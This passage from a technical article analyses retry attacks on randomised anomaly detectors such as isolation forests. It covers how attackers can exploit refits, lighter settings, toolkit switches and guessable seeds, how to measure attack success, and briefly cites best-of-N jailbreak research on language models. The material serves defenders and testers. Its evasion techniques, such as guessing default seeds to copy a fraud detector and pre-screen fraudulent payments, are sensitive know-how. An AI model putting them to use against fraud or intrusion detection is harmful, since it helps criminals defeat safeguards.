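| 4 | 3.38 | 3.19 | 0.48 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the forest flags the first three submissions and accepts the fourth, although all four are identical. It accepts the fourth because the copies have formed a small cluster that it now classifies as normal, not because of chance. Here the retries cause the masking effect that Pelletier proved for large datasets.

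The effect depends on how much of the data the copies make up. If each tree draws 256 points from a million records, four copies will almost never land in the same tree. In Microsoft's isolation forest function, every tree uses the whole series by default. All four copies are then in every tree and add about 2.2 splits to the path, whereas the fraudulent payment in the bank example was 0.3 splits from the threshold.

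Other kinds of model can drift in the same way. Elastic warns that highly anomalous input increases the variance in its models, which widens the range of values they treat as normal. Users can revert to an earlier snapshot when a one-off event has distorted a model. Elastic's separate outlier detection jobs work on a fixed copy of the data. Each job runs once, so users have to create a new job to repeat the analysis.

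A defender can block this route by keeping flagged points out of the training data, but then the detector would never learn to accept the flagged points that are legitimate.

### Detectors that draw random numbers while scoring

A few detectors draw new random values for every query, without a refit or restart. The randomised spam forest and the low-voltage malware detector were built to do this. Variational autoencoders can do it as a side effect of their design.

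An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. A network trained on normal data rebuilds normal inputs well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. A variational autoencoder converts the input into a distribution over codes, with a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate. One common way to score an input is to draw $L$ codes at random from that distribution, rebuild the input from each, and average the $L$ errors.

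The average is noisy in the same way as a forest's score, with sampled codes in place of trees. Suppose the threshold is an error of 1.00, a malicious input has a long-run average error of 1.05, and the single-code error has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the errors are roughly normal, the network accepts the input 31% of the time with one code, 5.7% of the time with ten, and about three times in ten million with a hundred.

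Storing the fitted network doesn't protect against retries, because the random numbers aren't part of it. The simplest remedy is to score the input from the mean code, which involves no sampling. Whether this detects anomalies equally well depends on the data.

AWS's description of SageMaker's random cut forest leaves it unclear whether a retried point could get a different score. To score a new point, the program temporarily inserts it into each tree and rebuilds the tree as though the point had been in the sample from the start. AWS calls this rebuilding equivalent to the training process, which makes random cuts, so the score could vary between runs. But AWS also defines the score as an expected change in complexity, which a program can calculate exactly without making random cuts. A customer could find out by submitting one point twice to the same trained forest and comparing the scores.

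### Lighter settings under load

A busy defender might switch its detector to faster, less precise settings. In what Ahmed and Neamtiu call a resource attack, an attacker whose point fails against the normal settings tries again after the switch. The attacker can wait for a busy period such as Black Friday, or cause the overload by hiring a network of computers to flood the defender with traffic, which costs \$5 to \$20 an hour according to the study. Hiring a network goes beyond the paper's description of an attacker who can only retry.

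The fast settings for the isolation forest used 50 trees of 64 points instead of 100 trees of 256, which halved the running time. On glass, one of the smaller datasets, 4 points flipped in a restart at the default settings and 16 at the fast ones. The table gives the averages over all 55 datasets.

| Detector and toolkit | True outliers newly accepted per restart, default and fast | True inliers newly flagged per restart, default and fast | Time saved |
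|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, scikit-learn | 4.43% and 5.71% | 2.87% and 6.26% | 50% |
| Robust covariance, scikit-learn | 2% and 4.9% | 1.1% and 2.7% | 9% |
| Isolation forest, MATLAB | 3.9% and 3.2% | 1.8% and 1.9% | 48% |

With scikit-learn's isolation forest, the faster settings helped the attacker a little and hurt honest users much more. On the optdigits handwritten digits, outliers newly accepted in a restart rose from 31 to 38, while legitimate points newly flagged rose from 470 to 1,102.

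For MATLAB's isolation forest, the fast settings lowered the share of newly accepted outliers from 3.9% to 3.2%, according to the paper's percentages. The paper reports this as an increase by a factor of 1.22, apparently because it divided 3.9 by 3.2 instead of 3.2 by 3.9. The claim that faster settings always help the attacker therefore fails for one of the three detectors.

The percentages also describe restarts within the fast mode, not the switch into it. The switch changes every point's long-run score because the forest uses smaller subsamples. The typical path length $c(n)$, for instance, drops from 10.25 to 7.49. Some points will cross the threshold and stay across it for as long as the new settings last. For those points one attempt is enough, and for the rest further attempts help only if the defender keeps refitting.

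Ahmed and Neamtiu argue that real-time security needs speed, but they give no example of a product that switches to lighter settings under load. A defender with a stored forest has little reason to switch. With 100 trees of depth 8, scoring a point takes at most 800 splits, and cutting that to 300 would rarely relieve an overloaded server. In SageMaker, the number of trees is set at training and cannot go below 50, so an operator would have to train a second forest to switch to.

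The study also searched for settings that avoid the trade-off. For the isolation forest, letting each tree use more of the features reduced flips without adding time. Trees in scikit-learn already use all the features by default, so its users gain nothing from this change. For robust covariance, fitting the core to a larger share of the data reduced flips but took longer.

### A change of toolkit

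Companies sometimes replace the software toolkit that runs their detector, perhaps because its developers have abandoned it or someone has found a serious vulnerability in it. In the inconsistency attack, the new toolkit accepts a point that the old one flagged.

Ahmed and Neamtiu suggest that attackers could learn of a switch through banner grabbing, which means reading the software names and versions that a server sends when someone connects. But a banner usually identifies the web server, not a statistics library running behind it. Without knowing about the switch, an attacker can still send the same point once a day until the answer changes.

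The study compared the toolkits' labels on the same 55 datasets, running each implementation that uses random numbers 50 times. The table shows the average share of previously caught outliers that the new toolkit accepted.

| Switch | Isolation forest | One-class SVM | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn to MATLAB | 2.81% | 82.9% | 0.15% |
| MATLAB to scikit-learn | 1.13% | 7.6% | 0.05% |
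| scikit-learn to R | 17.6% | 58% | 0.39% |
| R to scikit-learn | 0.22% | 20.4% | 0.32% |
| MATLAB to R | 11.6% | 26.9% | 0.40% |
| R to MATLAB | 0.81% | 43.2% | 0.35% |

The paper's text gives different figures for the one-class SVM in two places, one of which reverses the direction of the switch. The figures here come from the paper's table.

Switching isolation forests from scikit-learn to R let through 17.6% of the outliers that scikit-learn had caught, while switching back let through almost none and newly flagged 6.81% of the legitimate points. R's forest flags fewer points overall. The study used 500 trees and the same sampling fractions in all three toolkits, so sampling noise should explain only a small part of the gap. The most likely cause is the threshold, which each toolkit handles differently. Ahmed and Neamtiu advise defenders to match thresholds when they switch toolkits,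 and they give the equivalent settings. For example, scikit-learn's automatic setting corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in R.

The 82.9% for the one-class SVM probably reflects how many points scikit-learn flags. Its default allows up to half the training points to fall outside the boundary. If it flags 500 of 1,000 points and MATLAB flags 50, at least 450 of the 500 must become inliers, however good either detector is. The reverse switch newly flagged 47.3% of the legitimate points, which fits this explanation. The study matched the kernel and its width but apparently not this setting, and it lists the setting's defaults among the differences between the toolkits.

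Matching settings across toolkits can make the local outlier factor's results much more consistent. In the 2022 study, Ahmed and Neamtiu ran it mostly at default settings, and R's output agreed with that of the other two toolkits no more than would be expected by chance. For the 2024 comparison, they gave all three toolkits the same cut-off (1.5) and number of neighbours (20), and on average fewer than 1% of labels changed. The change can still be much larger on individual datasets. On breastw, switching from scikit-learn to R newly flagged 66 of 288 legitimate points (22.9%).

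Matching settings helps less with the one-class SVM. When Ahmed and Neamtiu (2023) applied scikit-learn's assumed share of outliers to the other toolkits, the adjusted Rand index between scikit-learn and MATLAB rose from 0.02 to 0.48, a large improvement that still leaves a good deal of disagreement. MATLAB's random approximation of the kernel probably accounts for some of it.

Each of these percentages describes a single switch between toolkits. Once the company has moved from scikit-learn to R, sending the point again tests it against R's detector and does not repeat the switch. For example, neither toolkit's one-class SVM uses random numbers, so the lowest, average and highest shares of newly accepted outliers are all exactly 58%. An attacker whose point is in that 58% gets through on every attempt after the switch, and retrying does not help attackers whose points are in the other 42%.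 If the new toolkit's detector does vary between runs, later retries are an ordinary restart attack and succeed at the restart rate, not the switching rate.

### Which deployments are exposed

The time between draws matters as much as the chance of success on each one. A new forest accepts the fraudulent payment in 6.7% of runs, so the criminal needs 15 draws on average. Suppose the data stay the same and the criminal sends the payment about every three minutes, the pace that Cloudflare's login rules allow. If each attempt meets a new forest, the payment will be accepted after about 45 minutes on average.

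| When the detector draws new random numbers | Average time until acceptance |
|---|---|
| At every request, through a refit or while scoring | under an hour |
| At a nightly refit | about two weeks |
| At a monthly refit | more than a year |
| Never, because the operator keeps one fit or one seed and the same data | no acceptance, unless the first attempt succeeds |

The systems most at risk are those in the first row that judge each submission separately and act on a single acceptance. They include networks that sample while scoring, and in-house services that call *fit_predict* on every new batch without setting a seed. A nightly refit is a smaller risk, but it still matters if an attack stays useful for weeks. Products that count events over an hour, such as Splunk's login search, are poor targets because each retry adds to the count.

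The number of companies that run exposed detectors is unknown. Product documentation describes how the makers intend a detector to be used, but programmers can ignore it. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of a retry attack on a live anomaly detector. An operator could easily start measuring this by sending a flagged test record to the company's own system several times over a few weeks and logging both the score and the label. If the score changes while the training data stay the same, a retry can meet a different detector, even if the label has not flipped yet.

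## How to measure the attacker's chance of success

If every retry meets a newly fitted detector, an attacker's chances depend on the acceptance probability $p(x)$ of the malicious point and on the number of tries, $k$. All $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p(x))^k$, so the chance of at least one acceptance is

$$S_k(x) = 1 - (1-p(x))^k.$$

Retrying can make an attacker likely to succeed even when $p(x)$ is small. If $p(x)$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is about 60%, although each try has the same 1% chance. This example comes from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce something its makers trained it to refuse. Several methods from research on jailbreaks also apply to anomaly detectors.

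A test normally covers many malicious points. For $M$ of them, the success rate within $k$ tries is the average of their separate chances:

$$\bar S_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p(x_i))^k\right].$$

### Compounding an average

Averaging the acceptance probabilities before applying the formula for $k$ tries can greatly overestimate the attacker's chance of success. Suppose a tester has 100 malicious points. The detector never accepts 90 of them, accepts each of another 8 in 5% of runs, and accepts each of the last 2 in half of all runs. The average acceptance probability is 1.4%.

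| Tries | Actual success rate | Result of compounding 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 13% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 51% |
| 500 | 10% | 99.9% |

The actual success rate can never exceed 10%, because 90 of the 100 points never get through. Compounding the average assumes that every point has a 1.4% chance on each try, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. With more than one try, this method overestimates the success rate whenever some points are more likely to get through than others.

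The example also shows that an attacker's chance of success falls with each refusal. An attacker who holds one of the 100 points, picked at random, has a 1.4% chance on the first try, a 0.25% chance on the next try after 10 refusals, and a 0.03% chance after 50. The detector has not changed, but an attacker who has failed 50 times almost certainly holds one of the 90 hopeless points.

An attacker who holds all 100 points and needs only one accepted has a much better chance of success. If a new detector is fitted for each point, sending each point once succeeds 83% of the time.

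A test with a single try can rank two detectors in the wrong order. Suppose detector A accepts each of 100 malicious points in 1% of runs, while detector B always accepts 5 of them and never accepts the other 95. With one try per point, the attacker gets 1% of the points past A and 5% past B, so A looks better. After 50 tries per point, 39% have got past A and still only 5% past B. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal between two ways of attacking the language model GPT-4.1-mini, in which the method that did worse on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

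### What 4.4% per restart leaves open

The best-known figure from the 2024 attack study is that a restart of scikit-learn's isolation forest newly accepts 4.4% of the true outliers. This figure alone doesn't determine an attacker's chance of success over many retries. If every caught outlier had an independent 4.4% chance of being accepted at each restart, 90% would be accepted at least once in 50 restarts. If the detector instead accepted 8.9% of the caught outliers in half of all runs and never accepted the rest, one retry would still succeed for 4.4% of them, but 50 retries would succeed for only 8.9%.

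We can't tell from the 4.4% alone which number is right. Ahmed and Neamtiu chart the results of 50 runs for each dataset but give no average that would settle it. Compounding can greatly overestimate the attacker's chance on individual datasets. On the wine data, 23.6% per restart would compound to practically 100% over 50 restarts, but the detector newly accepted 70% of the outliers at least once in that many restarts.

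### What the flippable ratio counts

The flippable ratio, the share of points whose label changes at least once over a series of runs, has a simple relation to the success curve. A point escapes the count only if all $R$ runs give it the same label, so its chance of being counted is

$$1-(1-p)^R-p^R = S_R(x) - p^R.$$

The table applies this to four malicious points and 50 runs.

| Acceptance probability | Chance of at least one flip in 50 runs | Chance of acceptance on the first try | Chance of acceptance within 10 tries |
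|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 2% | 18% |
| 50% | practically 100% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 98% | 64% | 98% | practically 100% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The flippable ratio counts the first and third points equally, though an attacker would much rather have the third. It leaves out the fourth, which is the most useful to the attacker, so a detector that accepted every attack in every run would have a ratio of zero.

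The ratio also depends on the number of runs. On the fertility dataset, it more than doubled between the fourth run and the thirtieth. A ratio from 30 runs is therefore not comparable with one from 50, and there is no natural point at which to stop. In its basic form, the ratio also counts legitimate points, which usually far outnumber the malicious ones.

For flips from caught to accepted, the 2024 study uses a narrower ratio but is inconsistent about its denominator. The definitions divide by $|O|$, the number of points the detector flags. The results divide by $|TO|$, the number of true outliers, which the paper describes in one place as the actual malicious input and in another as the malicious points that a run catches. Suppose a bank has 20 fraudulent payments. One run flags 50 payments, 15 of them fraudulent, and the next run accepts 3 of those 15. The rate is 6% if the denominator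 is all flagged payments, 15% if it is all fraudulent payments, and 20% if it is the fraudulent payments caught by the first run.

The choice may change the meaning of the wine result. In the 2022 study, the forest's worst run on the wine data caught no outliers. If the 50 runs in 2024 included one like it, every outlier the detector ever caught was also missed at least once, so 100% of the caught outliers flipped. The 70% figure could then only be a share of all the outliers, and the other 30% would be outliers the detector never caught, rather than ones it caught every time. An attacker holding one of those would succeed on the first try.

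Fairness research has a measure similar to the flippable ratio, called ambiguity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) studies prediction problems, such as forecasting whether an offender will reoffend, in which models of similar accuracy disagree about individuals. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) defines ambiguity as the share of points for which at least one such model gives a different decision from the best model. A person refused a loan has reason to complain if even one equally good model would have approved it, but an attacker needs to know how often such a model turns up.

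### A protocol

A tester can measure the success curve directly:

1. Fix the training data, the settings and the software version. If the deployed detector has the suspect point in its training data, put the point there in the test as well, one malicious point at a time or in realistic numbers, because several similar points can hide one another.
2. Fit the detector $R$ times with a different seed each time. Check that the scores do change, since some toolkits reuse one seed by default.
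3. After each fit, record every malicious point's label, its score and the threshold.
4. For each point, divide the number of acceptances $c$ by $R$ to estimate $p(x)$, and calculate a binomial confidence interval.
5. Plot the average success rate against the number of tries.

An evaluation should report the first-try miss rate and the false-alarm rate alongside the success curve. The first-try miss rate is the curve's height at $k=1$, and the curve's rise above that height is what the attacker gains by retrying. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate points that the detector flags. It matters because a detector that flags everything would keep the attacker's success at zero but be unusable.

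Lucas and colleagues drew a plot of this kind for randomised smoothing, a defence that votes over noisy copies of an image, and showed the fixed-noise version of the defence as a horizontal line. To save a great deal of computing, they classified the copies only once, then shuffled the results and cut them into groups to simulate votes of different sizes. The same method works for an isolation forest with a fixed threshold. The tester can grow a pool of 100,000 trees once and divide it into 1,000 forests of 100 trees or 200 forests of 500. The forests must not share trees, or their results will match too often.

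Putting the estimate $c/R$ straight into the formula for $S_k$ gives a result that is too low on average. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use an estimator without this bias:

$$\hat S_k = 1 - \binom{R-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{R}{k}.$$

The attacker's chance of success in $k$ tries can be estimated from $R$ test runs as the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain at least one acceptance. With one acceptance in 10 runs, half of the groups of five contain it, so the estimate for five tries is 50%. The direct formula, $1-(1-p)^k$ with $p=0.1$, gives 41%. The group-based estimate can't be calculated for more than $R$ tries.

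The same fitted detector labels all the malicious points in a run, and it may happen to miss many of them at once. The tester should therefore put an interval around the average curve by resampling whole runs, keeping each run's labels together. Treating 100 points in each of 50 runs as 5,000 independent results would make the interval much too narrow.

### How many runs are enough?

Running the detector 50 times on a single point, as in the 2024 study, gives a rough estimate of the point's acceptance probability. The fraudulent payment from the earlier sections has an acceptance probability of 6.7%, so it would typically get through in about 3 of 50 runs. The 95% confidence interval for that result is 1.3% to 16.5%. An attacker with 20 tries has a true chance of success of 75%, but the interval puts it anywhere between 22% and 97%. With 67 acceptances in 1,000 runs, that range narrows to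 between 66% and 83%.

If the detector accepts a point in none of $R$ runs, the acceptance probability $p(x)$ may still be above zero. Its 95% upper limit is $1-0.05^{1/R}$, or about $3/R$.

| Runs without an acceptance | Upper limit on $p(x)$ | Highest success rate within 10 tries | Highest success rate within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% | practically 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 95% |
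| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

Even if a detector catches a point in all 50 test runs, that point could still have a 95% chance of getting through within 50 tries. To show that an attacker has less than a 1% chance in 1,000 tries, a tester needs about 300,000 runs in which the point never gets through. If fitting the detector takes a tenth of a second per run, the test takes a little over eight hours. At a minute per run, it takes almost seven months.

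These limits apply to one point chosen in advance. If the tester wants to be 95% sure about 100 points at once, and none of them gets through, the limit on each rises from about $3/R$ to $7.6/R$.

### Predicting beyond the runs

The recorded scores contain more information than the labels. If a point's scores are normally distributed across runs, the tester can estimate $p(x)$ from their mean and standard deviation, even if the detector flagged the point in every run. If the threshold also varies between runs, the tester should instead use the difference between score and threshold in each run.

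The approximation works well for an isolation forest when the point is close to the threshold. Running the detector fifty times on the fraudulent payment, whose margin is 1.5 standard deviations, would typically give an interval of about 3% to 14%, somewhat narrower than the interval from counting labels.

At larger margins, small errors in the estimated mean and standard deviation cause much larger errors in $p(x)$. With a margin of four standard deviations and estimates from 50 runs, $p(x)$ could be anywhere between one in 1,300 and one in 1.5 million. An attacker with 1,000 tries would have about a 53% chance of success at the higher value and almost none at the lower.

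The normal formula can underestimate the acceptance probability in the tail, because path lengths in a tree are slightly skewed towards long paths, which favour acceptance. For a point at the end of 256 evenly spaced points, with 100 trees and no depth limit, the true probability at four standard deviations is 40% to 50% higher than the formula gives. At 1.5 standard deviations, the difference is less than 2%.

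The method can fail completely with robust covariance, because this detector's scores come in clumps. Suppose 99% of fits settle on the same core and flag a point by a wide margin, while 1% settle on another core and accept it. In a sample of 50 runs, there is a 61% chance that every run is of the first kind. The standard deviation is then zero, and the formula gives an acceptance probability of zero. The true probability is 1%, so an attacker with 1,000 tries is nearly certain to succeed.

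With those cautions, the formula gives a useful estimate of the margin an attacker can overcome by retrying. An attacker has an even chance of success with 50 tries at a margin of 2.2 standard deviations, 1,000 tries at 3.2, and a million tries at 4.8. Increasing the number of tries twentyfold, from 50 to 1,000, therefore raises the margin by less than half. For the bank's forest of 100 trees, the three margins are 0.44, 0.64 and 0.97 splits.

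Another way to extrapolate is to model how $p(x)$ varies over a whole set of attacks. Feng and colleagues assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit the two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to the number of successes for each attack prompt. The share of prompts that still fail after $k$ tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$. For example, if 60% of prompts succeed within 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the share that still fails would fall from 40% to about 16% after 1,000 tries. Using 100 tries per prompt, this method predicted success within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

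Schaeffer and colleagues explain why the average chance of repeated failure declines so gradually. For any one prompt, that chance falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but a few prompts with a tiny chance of success on each attempt slow the decline of the average. They found an exception in the language model Llama 3 8B IT, where every prompt succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so no such prompts slowed the decline.

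Nobody appears to have tested the Beta method on anomaly detectors, and it may suit them poorly. A Beta distribution gives every point some chance of acceptance, so the predicted success rate keeps rising towards 100% as the attacker retries. But many blatant outliers have no realistic chance of being accepted. In the example of 100 points, the curve should level off at 10%. A better model would assign $p(x)=0$ to a share of the points.

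### When tries share a detector

The formulas so far treat each try as a fresh draw. In a deployed system, the chance of success depends on how many different fits score the attacker's submissions. Suppose the bank refits every night on unchanged data, and a criminal sends the payment 20 times a day for five days. Only five different forests score the 100 submissions, so the chance of success is 29%, whereas the formula with $k=100$ gives 99.9%.

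Caching has the same effect. If a server stores its decision on an input and reuses it when the identical input returns, the detector doesn't run again until the stored entry expires. A tester who sends a point 50 times through such a server sees 50 identical labels and may wrongly conclude that the detector never varies.

Refits can also be partly dependent, because they share most of their training records. For the earlier fraudulent payment, with an average margin of 0.3 splits, suppose that the choice of records and the random numbers each add a standard deviation of 0.2. If both change at every try, 20 tries succeed 96% of the time. If the bank draws the records once and changes only the random numbers, 20 tries succeed about 62% of the time, averaged over the sets of records it might have drawn. The rate is lower because some sets give the payment a margin so large that repeating the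 attempt doesn't help.

An operator can check the logs for dependence between runs. If a test point is accepted on 14 of 100 nights and the runs are independent, there should be about two pairs of consecutive nights with an acceptance on both. Ten such pairs would suggest that acceptances cluster.

Dependence of this kind lowers the attacker's chances, so a laboratory test with independent seeds overestimates them. The exception is a detector that learns from the retries, as in the earlier example where the fourth identical copy got through. Its $p(x)$ changes from one try to the next, so the tester has to replay whole sequences of submissions, starting each sequence from the same clean state, and record which try succeeds first.

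### Choosing the malicious points

Most public benchmarks are of little use for measuring an attacker's chance of success, because they consist of outliers that no attacker designed, many of them easy to spot. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025) tested a deliberately crude rule that counts how many of a point's features lie in the lowest or highest 5% of the training values. On ADBench, a large collection of datasets, the rule ranked second of five methods, with no statistically significant difference from the others. This suggests that many benchmark outliers have extreme values in single features, which an attacker would try to avoid.

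Röchner and colleagues treat fraud and network intrusion as a separate category because attackers hide these anomalies on purpose. Each one looks normal in isolation and often stands out only when compared with nearby points. A test on obvious outliers probably understates how much retries help such attackers, because the detector would reject many of those outliers on every try.

Mislabeled test data can also distort the measurement. *When Identical Rows Disagree* (2026) audits anomaly detection benchmarks and finds that 21.3% of the datasets contain identical rows with conflicting labels. If a row labeled malicious is identical to one labeled legitimate, a detector that scores rows by their features alone can't tell them apart, so a tester learns little about the effect of randomness when the malicious row is accepted. In 51.4% of the datasets, some rows appear in both the training and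 the test data. The paper notes that repeated rows aren't necessarily errors, but a tester should at least count them separately.

A bank would do better to start from real frauds and vary what a criminal could vary, such as the amount or the time of day, keeping only the versions that would still make money. The set should range from crude attempts to careful ones, with a separate curve for each group, because an average over all of them depends on how many of each kind the tester included. Feng and colleagues likewise warn that their fitted parameters describe one set of prompts and may change with another.

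A tester who selects points because they flipped in an earlier experiment must measure their acceptance probabilities with new runs. Suppose 1,000 points each have an acceptance probability of 0.2%. In 50 runs, about 95 of them will be accepted at least once, and each of those will appear to have a probability of 2% or more. Using the same runs to select the points and to estimate their probabilities would therefore overstate those probabilities at least tenfold.

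### Published measures for single points

Several researchers have proposed ways to measure how stable a detector's decisions are. Most of these methods change the training data between runs, whereas the protocol above changes only the seed.

*Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values* (Bashari, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to that protocol. Its detectors vary between runs because they split the reference data at random into a training set and a calibration set. The team repeated the analysis 100 times on the same data and test points, and recorded whether each point was flagged. They calculated the variance of each point's result across the runs, then averaged it over the points. They also report the share of true outliers found and the share of flagged points that weren't outliers, so a detector can't look good merely by flagging nothing.

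For a point with acceptance probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. In the example of 100 malicious points, the average variance is 0.0088. But 89 points with a 1% chance of acceptance each and 11 with no chance would give the same average. With fifty tries per point, the attacker would then get about 35 points accepted instead of 9.4. The two cases can be distinguished using the raw labels from the 100 analyses.

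ExCeeD avoids repeated fitting. Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis, in *Quantifying the Confidence of Anomaly Detectors in Their Example-Wise Predictions*, designed it to estimate how likely a point is to keep its label if the detector had learned from different data. It needs only the number of training points $n$, the assumed share of outliers $\gamma$, and the number $t$ of training points that score no higher than the point in question. From these it calculates

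$$\hat p_s = \frac{1+t}{2+n}, \qquad P(\text{flagged}) = \sum_{i=n(1-\gamma)+1}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,\hat p_s^{\,i}\,(1-\hat p_s)^{n-i}.$$

With 1,000 training points and 5% assumed outliers, a payment that outscores 960 of them has about a 91% chance of being flagged again.

Perini and colleagues checked ExCeeD against 1,000 refits on random subsamples for each combination of 21 datasets and three detectors. ExCeeD was more accurate than a baseline that treats every label as certain in 52 of the 63 experiments. Its average error was 0.020, compared with 0.027 for the baseline. The gain was modest, presumably because most labels rarely change.

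ExCeeD has a serious gap for retry attacks because it holds the point's score fixed and lets only the threshold vary. The number of trees does not appear in its formula, so a forest of 10 trees and one of 10,000 get the same confidence if the point has the same rank in both. As the dataset grows, the confidence for any point off the threshold approaches certainty, even though a forest of 100 trees remains as noisy as before.

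ExCeeD's confidence can also be too low. When the threshold is the highest training score, as in MATLAB's default, a new point that scores above all the training points gets a confidence of only about 37% on large datasets. ExCeeD uses only the ranks of the scores, so a point that barely exceeds the highest training score gets the same 37% as one that exceeds it tenfold.

Perini and Davis (2023), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection*, turn this confidence into a margin, $|2P-1|$, where $P$ is the chance that the detector flags the point. The margin is 0 when both labels are equally likely and 1 when the label is certain. They prove that low margins occur only near the threshold, and they propose sending those points to a person. At the loosest setting their theorem allows, the person sees every point with a $P$ between 1.8% and 98.2%. This is sensible for a single decision, but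 a point just above this range still has about a 1.8% chance of being accepted on each try. If tries were independent, 50 of them would raise the chance of at least one acceptance to about 60%.

In *A Ranking Stability Measure for Quantifying the Robustness of Anomaly Detection Methods*, Perini, Galvin and Vercruyssen measure how stable the order of the points is, instead of their labels. They refit a detector on random subsets of the data and track each point's rank. They give more weight to changes near the threshold and average over all points to get a score between 0 and 1. The score settled after about 250 refits and had almost no correlation with AUROC (−0.05), so it measures something AUROC does not. It cannot be converted into an acceptance probability, because a point can move many places without crossing the threshold or cross it by moving just one.

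| Measure | What changes between runs | Result | Main limit for retry attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed protocol | Random numbers only | $p(x)$ for each point | Needs many runs for rare acceptances |
| Average label variance | Random split of the data | One figure per test set | Hides how the risk is spread |
| ExCeeD | Training data, by calculation | A probability for each point | Ignores noise in the point's own score |
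| Ranking stability | Training data, by refitting | One figure per detector | Measures ranks, not labels |
| Verdict instability | Reference data, by resampling | A standard deviation for each point | Ignores seeds, and needs a roughly normal score |

Lee and Kang proposed verdict instability, the last row, for image detectors. They also tested whether an ordinary anomaly score could replace it, which would avoid the resampling. Nine of the 11 scores they examined were highest for the images with the most reproducible verdicts, so setting aside the highest-scoring images as the most doubtful would have been worse than picking images at random.

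## What fixed seeds and deterministic detectors achieve

A fixed seed can stop the simplest retry attack. If the bank fixes the seed of its isolation forest, every refit on the same records builds the same trees. A payment flagged on Monday then gets the same score on every later attempt, so the criminal gains nothing by sending it again.

A detector can vary between fits even when its code sets a seed. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls* explains that passing an integer restarts the random numbers from the same point before each fit, so repeated fits are identical, while passing a generator object makes each fit continue from where the last one stopped. The guide recommends the object for programs that should give the same results each time they are run from the beginning. But a service that stays up and refits every hour would build a new forest each time if it used the object, so the programmer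 has to pass an integer to block retries.

### What one seed leaves open

A fixed seed doesn't reduce the share of malicious points that get through on the first try. In the earlier example of 100 malicious points with an average acceptance probability of 1.4%, a forest accepts an average of 1.4 points on the first try, whether or not its seed is fixed. If each try uses a new seed, an average of 9.4 points get through at least once in 50 tries. With a fixed seed, the average stays at 1.4, but those points get through on every try.

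Whether a fixed seed helps the bank depends on what the criminal wants. If the criminal sends 100 copies of the payment that has a 6.7% acceptance probability, the detector accepts 6.7 of them on average, whether the bank keeps one seed or changes it every time. With one seed, though, it accepts either all 100 or none. A fixed seed helps most when a single acceptance does the damage. When losses add up payment by payment, it leaves the average loss unchanged and makes the worst case worse. With a fixed seed, the criminal also learns from the first answer whether to continue or try a different payment.

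If an operator picks a seed because it catches 20 known frauds, the detector is no more likely to catch the next one than it would be with any other seed. scikit-learn warns that good results from one seed may be luck, and advises against tuning the seed. It is better to test the detector with many seeds and then deploy it with one chosen at random.

### Old seed, new records

The seed fixes the random numbers, but their effect depends on the data. One number might select row 1,017 for a subsample, and another might split a feature 62% of the way between its smallest and largest values. If the bank drops its oldest day of payments each night and adds the newest, row 1,017 holds a different payment the next day, and the same random numbers produce different trees.

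With a year of records, replacing one day hardly changes a payment's long-run score, but it changes the sampling noise. The fraudulent payment again has about a 6.7% chance of going unflagged each night, much as if the bank had changed the seed. A bank that only adds records to the end of the table may keep more of the old forest, depending on how the toolkit turns random numbers into row numbers.

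A fixed seed is most useful when the detector refits on unchanged data, but in that case the bank could get the same protection by storing the fitted forest. A fixed seed does very little when the detector refits nightly on a moving window of records. If the detector fits on each batch it checks, an attacker may be able to change the trees by adding a harmless payment to the batch.

### What R's default seed concealed

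The R package that appeared deterministic in 2022 is isotree. isotree's *Create Isolation Forest Model*, its manual page, gives 1 as the default seed.

When Ahmed and Neamtiu varied isotree's seed in 2023, its runs differed on 43 of 54 datasets but still agreed closely. The average adjusted Rand index was 0.98, compared with 0.78 for scikit-learn's isolation forest and 0.84 for MATLAB's. They attribute the agreement mainly to isotree's default of 500 trees. Using 500 trees instead of 100 should cut the noise in each score by more than half.

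Factors other than the number of trees probably contribute. isotree gives each tree up to 10,000 rows by default, and the largest dataset in the 2024 study had 7,200. If the study kept that default, every tree used all the data, so the sampling of points did not vary between runs. R's forest also flagged fewer points than scikit-learn's in the study, which may leave fewer points close to the threshold.

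### Guessing the seed

Anyone can look up a default seed. In *isolation-forest*, a library from LinkedIn's anti-abuse team (Verbus, 2019), it is 1. Seeds that people choose themselves are predictable too. *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy* (2023) cites several studies in which the chosen seeds cluster heavily on 0, 1, 42 and 1234.

An attacker who had the bank's training records, settings and software could try those four seeds in about a second. A correct guess would give them an exact copy of the detector. They could then run a hundred fraudulent payments through the copy and send the bank only those that pass.

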